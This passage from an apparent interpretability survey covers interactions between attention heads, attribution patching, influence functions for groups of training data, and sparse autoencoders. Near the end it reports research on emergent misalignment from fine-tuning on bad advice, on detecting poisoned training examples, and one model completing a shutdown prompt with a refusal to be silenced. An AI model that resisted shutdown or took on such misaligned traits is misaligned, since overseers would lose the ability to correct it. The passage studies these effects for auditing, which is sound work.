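Models other than GPT-2 have no labelled backup heads. In eight of them, with up to 8 billion parameters, the team removed four induction heads and ten more heads selected using the score, then measured how badly the models continued repeated sequences. Removing the selected heads did more damage than removing random ones in every model, 6.7 times as much on average across model families. But heads selected using the attribution method that had reached only 0.665 on GPT-2 did 6.9 times as much damage on average.

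### What noising and denoising measure

Instead of zeroing a head, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) replaces the head's activation with its value from a prompt that has the same template but different names. The paper's margins are therefore not comparable with those above.

Their analysis treats the network as two parts. Part A is the head under study, and part B is everything that reaches later layers without passing through it. Each part can carry information from the clean prompt or from the corrupted one, so v(AB) is the clean run and v(∅) the corrupted run. Denoising the head gives v(A), and noising it gives v(B). Causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics concerned with the routes by which causes act, supplies the names:

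- Pure indirect effect, from denoising: PIE = v(A) − v(∅)
- Natural indirect effect, from noising: NIE = v(AB) − v(B)
- Interaction: INT = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅)

It follows that NIE = PIE + INT, so the effects measured by noising and denoising differ by exactly the pairwise interaction between the head and the rest of the network.

Noising reveals a head that forms an AND with the rest of the network, and denoising reveals one that forms an OR, as with any pair of parts. The heads of the GPT-2 circuit show both patterns. Heads are labeled by layer and number, counting from zero, so L9H9 is head 9 of layer 9.

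| Head | Role | Denoising (PIE) | Noising (NIE) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Primary name mover | 2.58 | 0.29 | −2.28 |
| L9H6 | Primary name mover | 1.09 | −0.47 | −1.56 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.02 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 | −1.25 | 0.37 |

Denoising ranks L9H6 second among all 144 heads, while noising ranks it 142nd and suggests that the model would do better without it. L8H6 ranks 133rd under denoising and first under noising. It steers later heads away from "John", which cannot restore "Mary" in a run whose prompt contains neither name. By contrast, the output of a name mover such as L9H6 already carries "Mary", regardless of the prompt in the rest of the run.

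A hypothetical circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda shows that position in the network also matters. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a later neuron that responds to the two words together. Corrupting either component breaks the behaviour. Restoring the neuron alone repairs it, because the neuron's clean activation already includes the head's contribution, so an investigator who only used denoising (restoring clean activations in a corrupted run) would miss the head.

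A negative INT doesn't mean that a head is a backup for any particular group. Wang and colleagues chose as their eight backups heads whose effect passed a threshold once the primaries were removed, and found that only four of them behave like name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report a negative INT for all four, but three of them have about the same effect whether or not the primaries are present. Other heads do respond to the removal. The effect of L10H2 grows from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 switches from lowering the margin by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. The eight backups used as the answer key for conditional co-ablation are therefore a mixed group.

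Interactions between large groups of heads can be even larger. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. Ablating all 144 lowered it by 3.68, less than ablating the circuit alone. The heads outside the circuit therefore raise the margin when the circuit is intact, but shift it towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated.

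### When the interactions are small

Every attention head in a transformer has a bypass. The residual stream carries the output of earlier layers past the head, and the other heads in its layer add their own outputs. Later layers receive only the sum of all these outputs, including the head's own. When an experimenter patches one head, the bypass still carries activations from the original prompt, and any nonlinearity in the later layers makes the effect of the patch depend on those activations. The size of this interaction depends on three further quantities.

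Let δ_M be the change in the head's output between the two prompts, and δ_B the change in the bypass. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ contains the second derivatives of the final output with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. The interaction can therefore be no larger than the length of δ_M times the length of δ_B times the greatest curvature in that region. It is zero if the change of prompt leaves the head or the bypass unaffected, or if the later layers respond additively to the two changes.

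Noising and denoising should then give similar results when the two prompts are similar. The paper ranks all heads under each method and compares the two rankings by their rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is identical and around 0 when the rankings are unrelated. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. For Mary and John, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used new ones. It was 0.513 for Greater-Than, a task in which the model completes a range of years with a later year. The lowest values came from larger models, with 0.15 for the names task in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for Greater-Than in GPT-2 XL.

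Using more similar prompts, with the names swapped, almost eliminates the interactions, but all four induction heads then drop out of the top 26 heads under noising. Both prompts repeat a name, so patching between them reveals little about how the model detects repetition.

Benchmarks can also hide the problem. To test methods for finding circuits, researchers often use Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into a transformer whose mechanism is known in advance. Of 129 such models, 99 had no interaction larger than 0.00001 for any component or pair of inputs. Tracr stores each variable in its own directions of the residual stream, and each step of the program reads only the variables it needs, so the same calculation seldom uses both the head and its bypass. A method can therefore do well on these models without being tested on interactions like those found in GPT-2.

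### Backups or counterweights

Self-repair is the recovery of a model's behaviour after part of the model is ablated. In 2023, McGrath and co-workers found that later layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B compensated for the removal of an earlier layer, which they called the Hydra effect. The compensation was about 70%, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, so ablating a component that adds 1 to a logit would lower the logit by only about 0.3. In a broader study in 2024, Rushing and Nanda traced part of the effect to the normalisation steps between layers and part to a few neurons, and concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely.

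Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of this is not repair, because the compensating components already oppose the signal in the intact model and ablation only removes what they were opposing.

A head that always follows the same linear rule could look like a dormant backup. Suppose a name mover adds 2 to the margin, and a second head adds 1 minus half of whatever the name mover adds. In the intact model the second head adds 0, so removing it changes nothing. Removing the name mover leaves a margin of 1, and removing both leaves 0. The separate losses sum to 1 and the joint loss is 2, as they might with a dormant backup.

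Deleting a component can't separate the two accounts, because it tests only one altered level of the signal. Ahmad and colleagues varied the level in small steps. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. They then set the core's level with a dose, λ. The core has its normal value at λ = 1, the value from the opposite statement at λ = −1, and a value halfway between at λ = 0.

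If another component switches on when the core fails, its contribution should stay level and then rise. With a fixed coupling it should follow a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. Of the 81 neurons and other directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. γ was negative for 52 of these, which makes them counterweights. One such neuron in Gemma lowered the margin by 2.1 in the intact model, and its contribution rose to 3.9 as the dose fell. The size of the slopes correlated with how well the core's output weights matched each direction's input weights, and this match can be calculated without running the model.

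The dose scale also helps to explain why ablation methods disagree. If the core's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, setting it to 2 removes the difference between them. Setting it to 0 goes further than a swap would, to λ = −2. The dose from zeroing therefore depends on each pair's activations, and the experimenter doesn't choose it.

In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach in the names circuit followed the line, all as counterweights. An experiment by Gong and colleagues also suggests a linear response. When they scaled down the primaries' outputs in four equal steps, the average loss from also removing a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The increase is almost perfectly linear, with no sign of a threshold at which the backups become active.

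Components also oppose one another in ordinary runs. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reversed what the previous one had written, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The pattern develops during pretraining, and a layer's correction grows with the strength of the previous layer's output. But GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so it can't explain the backups in that model.

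The evidence for fixed couplings is good but incomplete. The main experiments cover one task and one output position, the test doses can't rule out other smooth curves, and the response levels off beyond a full reversal. Fixed couplings also would not make single ablations reliable, because a linear counterweight produces the same discrepancy between separate and joint removal as a backup that switches on, as the example with two heads shows.

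### A faster estimate and its correction

Patching every component separately is slow in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, by taking the slope of the output with respect to each activation and multiplying it by the change that a patch would make. This assumes that the output follows a straight line. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a second-order term. If M is the output score, a the activation and δ the change, then

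M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where H contains the second derivatives of M with respect to that activation. One additional backward pass through the network gives the new term without computing H in full. The curvature that matters comes from all the layers after the patch. When Zhang and Wang used only the curvature of a neuron's own activation function, the error exceeded 750%, which was worse than making no correction.

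For large patches, the method divides the change into steps and corrects each one, so the bound on the remaining error shrinks with the square of the number of steps. The errors below are averaged over the five components with the largest true effects and expressed as a share of the range of effects.

| Model and task | Uncorrected | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
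| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

In Pythia the patch moves the activations so far that a single correction overshoots. On factual recall the correction barely helps.

A high ratio of the second-order term to the first-order term can also indicate an inaccurate estimate. In Pythia 410M, flagging every estimate with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of those that were off by more than half, though only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large. In the GPT-2 circuit, head L4H11 ranks 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching. The method flags this head, and the correction moves it up to 12th.

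Even a perfect correction would only reproduce the effect of patching one component. An OR can be written as x + y − xy, with both parts at 1. The slope with respect to x is 1 − y = 0, and the second derivative with respect to x is also 0. Attribution patching therefore gives x a score of 0, and the correction adds 0. Exact patching also gives 0, because removing x alone changes nothing. The drop in output from removing both parts comes from the product xy, which is captured only by the derivative with respect to x and y together. Zhang and Wang leave out these cross terms because the number of calculations needed to measure them all grows with the square of the number of components.

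### Ruling a component out

If an auditor removes a head and a dangerous behaviour doesn't change, the test shows that the rest of the model can produce the behaviour without that head, on these prompts and with this replacement for the head's output. It doesn't show that the head is not responsible, because the head may still be producing the behaviour in the intact model. In GPT-2, for example, L9H6 copies the correct name, yet ablating it raises the margin.

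Denoising is a second check that takes little compute and can expose a head whose loss the rest of the model would compensate for. Neither test checks every set of heads that might act together. With 144 heads there are 10,296 pairs and 487,344 trios, and larger models have many more. Conditional co-ablation makes the search practical once the auditor knows which heads to remove first, but choosing them is a separate problem. If removing a component stops a harmful behaviour on the test prompts, it would be wise to look for heads whose effect has grown, since they may restore the behaviour on other prompts.

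All this evidence comes from harmless tasks, such as choosing between two names, completing a date or judging a simple statement. The most detailed results concern GPT-2 small, and the largest models in these experiments have about 9 billion parameters. None of the papers reports a case where an interaction between components overturned a conclusion about safety.

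## Adding up the influence of training examples

The parts of a set function can also be a model's training examples. When a model gives a harmful answer, an investigator may want to know which training examples caused it. Training data attribution scores each example to try to identify them. The set function takes a set of examples and returns the behaviour of a model trained only on that set, such as its loss on a test question (a measure of how badly it predicts the right answer). Computing each value requires a full training run, so most methods use a single trained model to estimate the effects of removing examples.

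### Where the sum comes from

The usual estimate relies on influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s. Suppose training finds the parameters θ that minimise the total loss over all examples. We can remove a group S gradually by subtracting a fraction t of its members' losses from the total, so that the group counts in full at t = 0 and is fully removed at t = 1.

The gradient of the total loss is zero at the minimum, and the parameters must move as t grows to keep it at zero. Let gᵢ be the gradient of example i's loss and H the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, both evaluated at the original model's parameters. Differentiating the zero-gradient condition with respect to t shows that the parameters start to move at the rate H⁻¹ Σ gᵢ, summed over S.

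Two approximations complete the estimate. The first is that the parameters keep moving at this initial rate until t = 1. The second is that the behaviour f responds to the move in a straight line, with its present slope ∇f. Together they give

f(without S) − f(with S) ≈ ∇fᵀH⁻¹ Σ gᵢ = Σ ∇fᵀH⁻¹gᵢ

Each term in the last sum is the influence of one example. The influences add up because H, ∇f and the gradients keep their values from the full dataset. If the model is actually retrained, removing one example changes these quantities, and so changes the effect of removing the next.

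The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum where H is invertible. This is often false for large networks, so researchers replace H with an invertible approximation.

### Two near-duplicates

Suppose a single weight θ measures how strongly a model links a rare phrase to an unwanted answer. Only two training examples contain the phrase, and they differ by a comma, so we can treat them as identical. Each has a loss of ½(1 − θ)², which pulls θ towards 1, while a penalty of 0.05θ² pulls it towards 0. Training on k copies gives θ = k/(k + 0.1), which is 0.952 with both copies, 0.909 with one and 0 with neither.

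| Fall in θ | One copy removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|
| True effect, from retraining | 0.043 | 0.952 |
| Sum of the true single effects | 0.043 | 0.087 |
| Sum of the influence estimates | 0.023 | 0.045 |

Removing either example changes little, because the model can learn the same link from the other. The pair acts almost like an OR, since either example is nearly enough by itself, and the interaction is 0.952 − 0.909 − 0.909 + 0 = −0.866. Adding the exact effects of the two single removals would therefore leave out most of the effect of removing both. The influence estimates add up to even less, because the linear approximation also underestimates the effect of each single removal.

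*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula that shows when this matters. In a simple classifier, the effect of removing all k identical copies of an example is approximately their summed influence divided by 1 − kh, where h is one copy's share of the curvature in the example's own direction. The formula is exact for a quadratic loss like the one above. Here h is 1/2.1, so the sum for the two copies is too small by a factor of 21. If 20 further examples taught the same link, h would be 1/22.1, and the sum for removing two of them would be only 9% too low. The sum therefore fails badly when the group contains nearly all the evidence for something the model has learned, not whenever it contains duplicates.

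### Good rankings, low estimates

Koh and colleagues also tested summed influence on real data. They trained logistic regression, a classifier based on a weighted sum of the inputs, on five datasets for tasks such as filtering spam and recognising digits. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the examples. They put similar examples together in many of the groups to make the test hard. They then retrained the model without each group.

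The sums ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between predicted and actual effects, but the predicted effects were often far off in size. The sums usually underestimated the effect of removing a group, and they tend to overestimate the effect of adding one. Redundancy among examples would produce both errors, because removing the last copy of an example does more damage than removing the first, and adding the first copy helps more than adding the last.

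The high correlations surprised Koh and colleagues, who showed that nothing guarantees them. On artificial data, they constructed groups for which the summed influence had the opposite sign to a more accurate estimate. The range of group sizes may have contributed to the high correlations, because larger groups tend to have larger effects, and a sum captures this even if it ignores every interaction between examples.

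### A term for every pair

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, keep the first approximation but replace the second with a curve. Let uᵢ = H⁻¹gᵢ be the estimated shift in the parameters from removing example i, and let H_f contain the second derivatives of f. Their estimate is

change in f ≈ Σ ∇fᵀuᵢ + ½ ΣΣ κ(i, j), where κ(i, j) = uᵢᵀH_f uⱼ

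The double sum runs over all pairs in the group, including each example paired with itself. If f is a loss that curves upwards, κ is positive when two examples move the model in similar directions. Removing both then raises the loss by more than the sum of their influences predicts, or lowers it by less. This fits an exception that Koh and colleagues found. When removing a group lowered the test loss, the summed influences did not underestimate the effect.

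In classification, the sign of κ for two similar examples depends on whether their labels match. Two similar pictures of cats have a positive κ, so adding the second helps less than adding the first. A picture of a cat and a picture of a similar-looking dog have a negative κ, because together they help locate the boundary between the classes.

Heo and colleagues compared the estimates with the results of retraining on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a small image network. Most groups consisted of a random example and the 399 others whose model outputs were most similar to its own. The rank correlation between plain sums and the retraining results ranged from strong to nearly zero. Adding the pairwise term raised it in all six cases, by as much as 0.67. Groups were the same size within each dataset, so differences in size could not have raised the correlations.

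They also used the estimate to choose training data for Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Each method selected 13,534 of about 270,000 examples for each of seven tasks. Choosing the examples with the highest individual influence gave an average score of 57.31, worse than the 63.00 from random selection. Adding the pairwise term, which penalises candidates similar to those already chosen, raised the average to 66.85. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, individual influence scored 19.35, random selection 46.75 and the pairwise method 52.69. The extra calculation took about 50 seconds per task. The results are good evidence that redundancy harms selection, though two methods that simply looked for examples resembling the test questions did even better on GSM8K.

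However, the pairwise term would not correct the estimate in the example with two near-duplicates. If f is the loss ½(1 − θ)² on a test question about the rare phrase, removing both copies raises the loss by 0.499. The plain sum predicts a rise of 0.0022, and adding the pairwise term increases this only to 0.0032. Most of the interaction comes from how far θ moves, which the method still treats as additive. Recomputing H without the group, as Koh and colleagues did for their more accurate estimate, gives the right answer here but requires a new matrix inversion for every group. Basu and co-workers proposed a correction to the parameter shift in 2020 that needs less computation, but it was unstable in the tests by Heo and colleagues.

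*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores whole subsets of training examples instead of single examples. A subset's score is how much more uncertain a prediction becomes without that subset. Finding the best subset by this score is impractical, so the method searches instead for the examples that would most reduce the uncertainty if the model had only those to learn from. A second copy of an example then counts for less than the first. The method retrieved poisoned examples that the experimenters had planted in controlled attacks.

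A group's sum can also be near zero because its members have large effects in opposite directions. These effects cancel without interacting, like Mill's stream and drain, but the cancellation can hide influential examples. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) splits a group into clusters whose contributions still add up to the original estimate, then adjusts each cluster's weight to allow for curvature. The adjusted estimates were more accurate than plain sums, although accuracy was measured against a mathematical stand-in for retraining that penalises large changes to the model.

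### Assuming additivity on purpose

In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume additivity, meaning that the effect of removing any subset of training examples on a prediction is approximately the sum of those examples' individual scores. They also assume that only a few examples matter for each prediction. If both assumptions hold, one can find those few with far fewer measurements than there are examples, much as one could find a few heavy coins by weighing overlapping handfuls.

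The method has three steps:

1. Assign every training example to a fixed number of overlapping subsets. For each subset, learn a small adjustment to the finished model's activations that imitates the effect of training on that subset.
2. Apply each adjustment to a test prompt and record how much the loss changes.
3. Find a set of scores whose sums match these changes, with a penalty that pushes most scores to zero.

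If effects were exactly additive, the number of subsets needed to find k influential examples among n would grow as k·log(n/k). For 50 examples among 11.4 million, this expression is about 617. Dagli and colleagues used 1,000 subsets.

They tested the scores on four language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, comparing predicted and actual responses to training on 256 random subsets. The average rank correlation was between 0.16 and 0.18, the best of the methods compared, and scoring 500 prompts took less than ten hours for the largest model. But the correlation is low, so the scores predict only a small part of how the response varies between subsets.

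The correlation may be low because additivity fails, because the adjustments imitate training poorly, or both. The equations put both problems into one error term. The adjustments are also trained with a penalty for responses that do not add up, and without it the correlation for the smallest model falls from 0.158 to 0.096. This shows that an additive solver works better with additive measurements, but the comparison includes no solver that allows interactions.

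*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) introduced a method that provides better evidence for summing. The method differentiates through the whole training run to find how a small change in each example's weight would affect a prediction, then adds up these effects for any subset. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), MAGIC's predictions of the effects of removing data are nearly perfect. Much of the error in other sums may therefore come from inaccurate individual influences, not from adding them.

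However, random subsets are a weak test for large groups of duplicates. The subsets used to evaluate STRIDE each kept about 30% of the data. If a document appears 100 times, the chance that such a subset drops every copy is 0.7¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10¹⁶. A method could predict the response to every random subset and still be wrong about the effect of removing every copy.

### Tracing an unwanted behaviour

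Fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one field can make it give harmful answers in others, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) looked for the training examples responsible. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to a set of test questions were misaligned. They then removed examples and retrained.

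| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All examples | about 45% |
| Random 20% removed | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% removed | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% removed | almost 55% |
| Random 5% only | about 45% or slightly more |

Influence identifies examples that affect how often models give misaligned answers, since removing one fifth of the data raises the rate and removing a different fifth lowers it. In another test, models trained only on the most influential tenth gave misaligned answers about 40 percentage points more often than models trained only on the least influential tenth.

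But the effects are far from additive. Each of the twenty 5% portions of the full dataset would typically produce a rate of about 45% by itself, so adding their effects would predict a rate of 900%. Yet removing a random fifth of the dataset suggests that those examples contribute almost nothing. This is the OR pattern again, as with the backup heads in GPT-2. An investigator who removed the most influential fifth and saw the rate fall by five points could wrongly conclude that the bad advice was a minor cause.

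Repeated text raises a similar problem. Dagli and colleagues trained models on 100 copies of each of a set of leaked benchmark problems and checked whether attribution methods could find the copies. In one model, a gradient-based method called LoGRA gave near-zero scores to the copies of 18 of the 45 leaked problems. The experiment doesn't establish why, but a near-zero score would be correct as an estimate of the effect of removing one of the 100 copies, while the auditor wants to know the effect of removing all of them.

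It would therefore be sensible to group near-duplicates before scoring and to recompute the scores after each removal. In the example with two copies, removing one raises the estimated influence of the other from 0.023 to 0.083. Confirming that a training example caused an output still requires retraining without it. When a language model completed "When humans try to shut me down, I will" with a refusal to be silenced, STRIDE traced the answer to advice for federal contractors about a government shutdown. The similar wording makes the link plausible, but Dagli and colleagues present it as an illustration and did not retrain the model without that text.

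The retraining tests on emergent misalignment check whether the scores rank examples correctly, as do similar tests for "evil" and sycophantic traits in *Concept Influence* (2026). These tests do not compare a group's summed influence with the change in misalignment after the group is removed. Heo and colleagues made that comparison for groups of similar examples, but only for the test loss of small classifiers and regression models. None of these studies makes it for a harmful behaviour in a language model, where it would show how much of the cause a sum leaves out.

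## Sparse autoencoders and the "Starbucks" problem

Attribution methods add up effects on an output. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead describes the activations at one point inside a network as a sum of entries from a dictionary. Researchers train it on millions of activations and hope that each entry will match a concept a person can recognise.

Let x be one activation, which in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers. The SAE processes it in three steps:

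1. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and sets negative results to zero. This gives one number for each dictionary entry, of which there may be 16,384 or more.
2. The sparsity step sets most of these numbers to zero. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps only the k largest, and k might be 64. The result is z, the list of feature strengths.
3. The decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = b + Dz, where each column of D is a dictionary direction and b is a constant.

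Training reduces the squared distance between x and x̂. Some SAEs replace the fixed k with a penalty on active features.

The decoder reconstructs the activation as a sum, x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …. Once the strengths z₁, z₂, … are fixed, the first feature contributes z₁d₁ regardless of which other features are active, and the same holds for the rest. The encoder is not additive, because one strong feature can push another out of the top 64. Whether the activation itself is a sum of feature contributions is an empirical question.

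### More concepts than dimensions

A space with 768 dimensions has at most 768 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably represents far more features than that. Superposition is the idea that networks store the extra features by letting their directions overlap. This overlap causes interference, because a reading along one feature's direction also picks up other active features.

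Interference is tolerable when few features are active at once. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives an example in which a network stores two nonnegative features in a single dimension as h = f₁ − f₂. Reading positive values of h as f₁ and negative values as f₂ produces an error only when both features are active, which is rare if both are sparse. A purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. An SAE therefore needs a nonlinear encoder to recover the features, even though its decoder only adds.

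The linear representation hypothesis holds that activations are sparse sums of feature directions. If it is true, an SAE has the right form to recover the features. Sparse recovery theory is also encouraging. Shi and colleagues report that, in theoretical models, a linear readout that works for every combination of active features needs a width that grows almost quadratically with the number of active features, while methods that exploit sparsity need a width only about proportional to that number, up to a logarithmic factor.

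### Star, coffee and Starbucks

*PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) argues that concepts often combine in ways that a sum misses. Its main example is the coffee chain Starbucks. Suppose a dictionary has one direction for "star" and one for "coffee", which are the first two axes below, and the brand's representation also has a component along a third axis.

| Text is about | Activation | Best sum of "star" and "coffee" |
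|---|---|---|
| A star | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Coffee | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Coffee under the stars | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Starbucks | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |

Adding "star" and "coffee" in any amounts leaves the third coordinate at zero, so the reconstruction is the same for the brand as for a text that merely mentions a star and coffee. The SAE can fix this with a separate entry for Starbucks. The sparsity step favours an entry pointing along (1, 1, 1), because the SAE can then represent the brand with one active feature instead of three. With that entry, the SAE reconstructs all four rows exactly, and its decoder is still a sum.

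The Möbius transform does the same thing when it turns any set function into a sum by giving each pair its own term. But nothing in the dictionary connects the Starbucks entry with stars or coffee, and Koromilas and colleagues object that such a dictionary hides how the network builds complex concepts from simple ones. One could reply that Starbucks is a concept in its own right, since nobody could work out what the company is from the words "star" and "coffee". Whether the third axis counts as an interaction therefore depends on which entries the dictionary already contains.

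### Adding products to the decoder

PolySAE keeps the usual encoder but adds products of feature strengths to the decoder:

x̂ = b + Az + λ₂B(z ⊗ z) + λ₃Γ(z ⊗ z ⊗ z)

z ⊗ z contains every product of two strengths, and z ⊗ z ⊗ z contains every product of three. The matrices B and Γ assign a direction to each product. Setting λ₂ and λ₃ to zero gives an ordinary SAE. In the example, B would map the product of "star" and "coffee" to the third axis.

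A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, too many to learn a separate direction for each. PolySAE forms a small number of weighted sums of the feature strengths, typically 64, squares each sum and multiplies the square by a learned direction. Squaring produces the pairwise products, since (pz₁ + qz₂)² = p²z₁² + 2pq·z₁z₂ + q²z₂². Cubing does the same for trios. Because all pairs share the same 64 directions, the extra terms add only about 3% to the SAE's parameters on GPT-2 small. The squares also contain z₁² and z₂², so the new terms partly fit how a single feature scales rather than how two features combine.

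Products do not fully solve the problem in the table. "Coffee under the stars" and "Starbucks" have the same strengths for both features, so the product is 1 in each case and the decoder adds the brand to both. No decoder can separate two inputs with the same z. The product helps if the strengths differ, or if the two features are rarely active together unless the text names the brand. An SAE processes one token at a time, which makes the second condition more plausible.

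Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with ordinary SAEs on four models of up to 2 billion parameters, using three sparsity rules on each, for twelve comparisons. In the main test, they picked the single feature whose average strength differed most between two classes of text and used it to classify new texts. PolySAE raised the F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses, by about 8 points on average. The gains ranged from roughly 12 points on GPT-2 small to 3 on Gemma 2 2B. Reconstruction error hardly changed, rising slightly in seven comparisons, staying the same in two and falling in three.

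If products made up much of the activations, the error should have fallen, because the new decoder can do everything the old one can. The higher F1 score doesn't show that the products are there, since the classifier uses only one feature from the encoder, though the product terms may lead training to a more useful encoder. Classification scores are also a weak guide to whether an SAE has found the network's own features. Shi and colleagues describe SAEs with some weights frozen at or near random values, which scored 0.69 on a similar test, against 0.72 for normally trained ones.

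Another experiment tested whether the product terms simply record which features tend to appear together. The strength of a pair's learned interaction had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often both features were active on the same token, compared with 0.82 for the covariance between features in an ordinary SAE. The correlation of 0.06 is good evidence that the product terms don't simply copy these frequencies, but random weights would also give a correlation near zero. The correlation of 0.82 is unsurprising, because covariance measures how features vary together.

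Some direct evidence suggests that the products are meaningful. GPT-4o mini rated 70,000 of the stronger pairs on how well their contexts matched a combination of the two features, and 8,550 of them, or 12%, scored above 0.9. A rate for randomly chosen pairs would make that result easier to judge. Koromilas and colleagues also added the directions for "Canada" and "oil" to GPT-2's activations, after which the model named the Keystone XL pipeline. But that intervention is itself a sum, and the later layers combined the two concepts.

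### Lines and circles

The linear representation hypothesis contains two claims that critics and defenders often treat as one. The first is that every feature lies along a line, so that only its strength can vary. The second is that activations are sparse sums of features. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) separate the two claims and dispute only the first.

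Their best-known counterexample is the days of the week. They grouped SAE dictionary entries that point in similar directions, then examined the part of each activation that a group reconstructs. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, one group arranged the seven days in order around a circle, and another did the same for the months. A line could put the days in order too, but Sunday and Monday would then be at opposite ends. The circle needs two dimensions, with each day at a point (cos θ, sin θ). Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active together. Their revised hypothesis is

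x = Σ Vᵢfᵢ

where fᵢ may now be several numbers instead of one, and Vᵢ places them in the feature's own plane or larger subspace. The features still add.

Some models also use the circles. Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On similar prompts about months, they got 125 and 143 out of 144. Engels and colleagues then moved the activation for the starting day to another day's place on the circle and set everything else in that activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. So the circle is enough to represent the day when the rest of the activation contains no competing information. GPT-2 small also has the circles, but answered only 8 of the 49 day prompts and 10 of the 144 month prompts correctly.

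However, a circle can also come from several one-dimensional features instead of one two-dimensional feature. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each chunk of Wikipedia text and trained a small network to compress this record and restore it. Each month was a yes-or-no feature with its own direction. Because January appears more often with December and February than with August, the network gave neighbouring months similar directions, and the twelve directions formed a circle. A linear decoder could still recover the individual months with an R² of 0.98.

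Interference, usually viewed as noise, can also help when features with overlapping directions tend to occur together. In the small network, "December" helps restore "Christmas". In 81% of the samples that contained "Beatles", the network restored the word better from its context than from the word alone.

Prieto and colleagues suggest telling the two kinds of circle apart by checking whether the arrangement follows which inputs occur together. They trained one network to add numbers on a clock face and another to give the direction from one city to another. Each pair appeared only once, so there were no correlations to exploit, but the networks still formed circles and maps because the tasks required angles and coordinates. The interventions on Mistral suggest that its weekday circle is also a value the model calculates with. This doesn't settle how the circle arose, since correlated words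 could have produced it before the model learned to use it, but the activation is a sum in either case.

### Curved features that still add

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, give up lines altogether but keep the sum. A manifold here is a smooth curve or surface, such as the circle of weekdays or a curve along which temperature rises. In an "additive mixture of manifolds", each activation is a sum of points, one from each of a few active manifolds:

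x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ)

where mᵢ is the position on manifold i. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, this is the ordinary linear representation hypothesis. An interaction would mean that the position on one manifold changed what another contributed, for example if the weekday circle shrank whenever the text was about holidays. The model rules this out by definition. Bhalla and colleagues use it because it allows exact analysis and do not claim that real networks satisfy it.

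An SAE can reconstruct a curved feature by dividing it into pieces. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows this for a circle, using SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 entries, each active on one arc. A neater solution would use the same small group of directions everywhere on the manifold.

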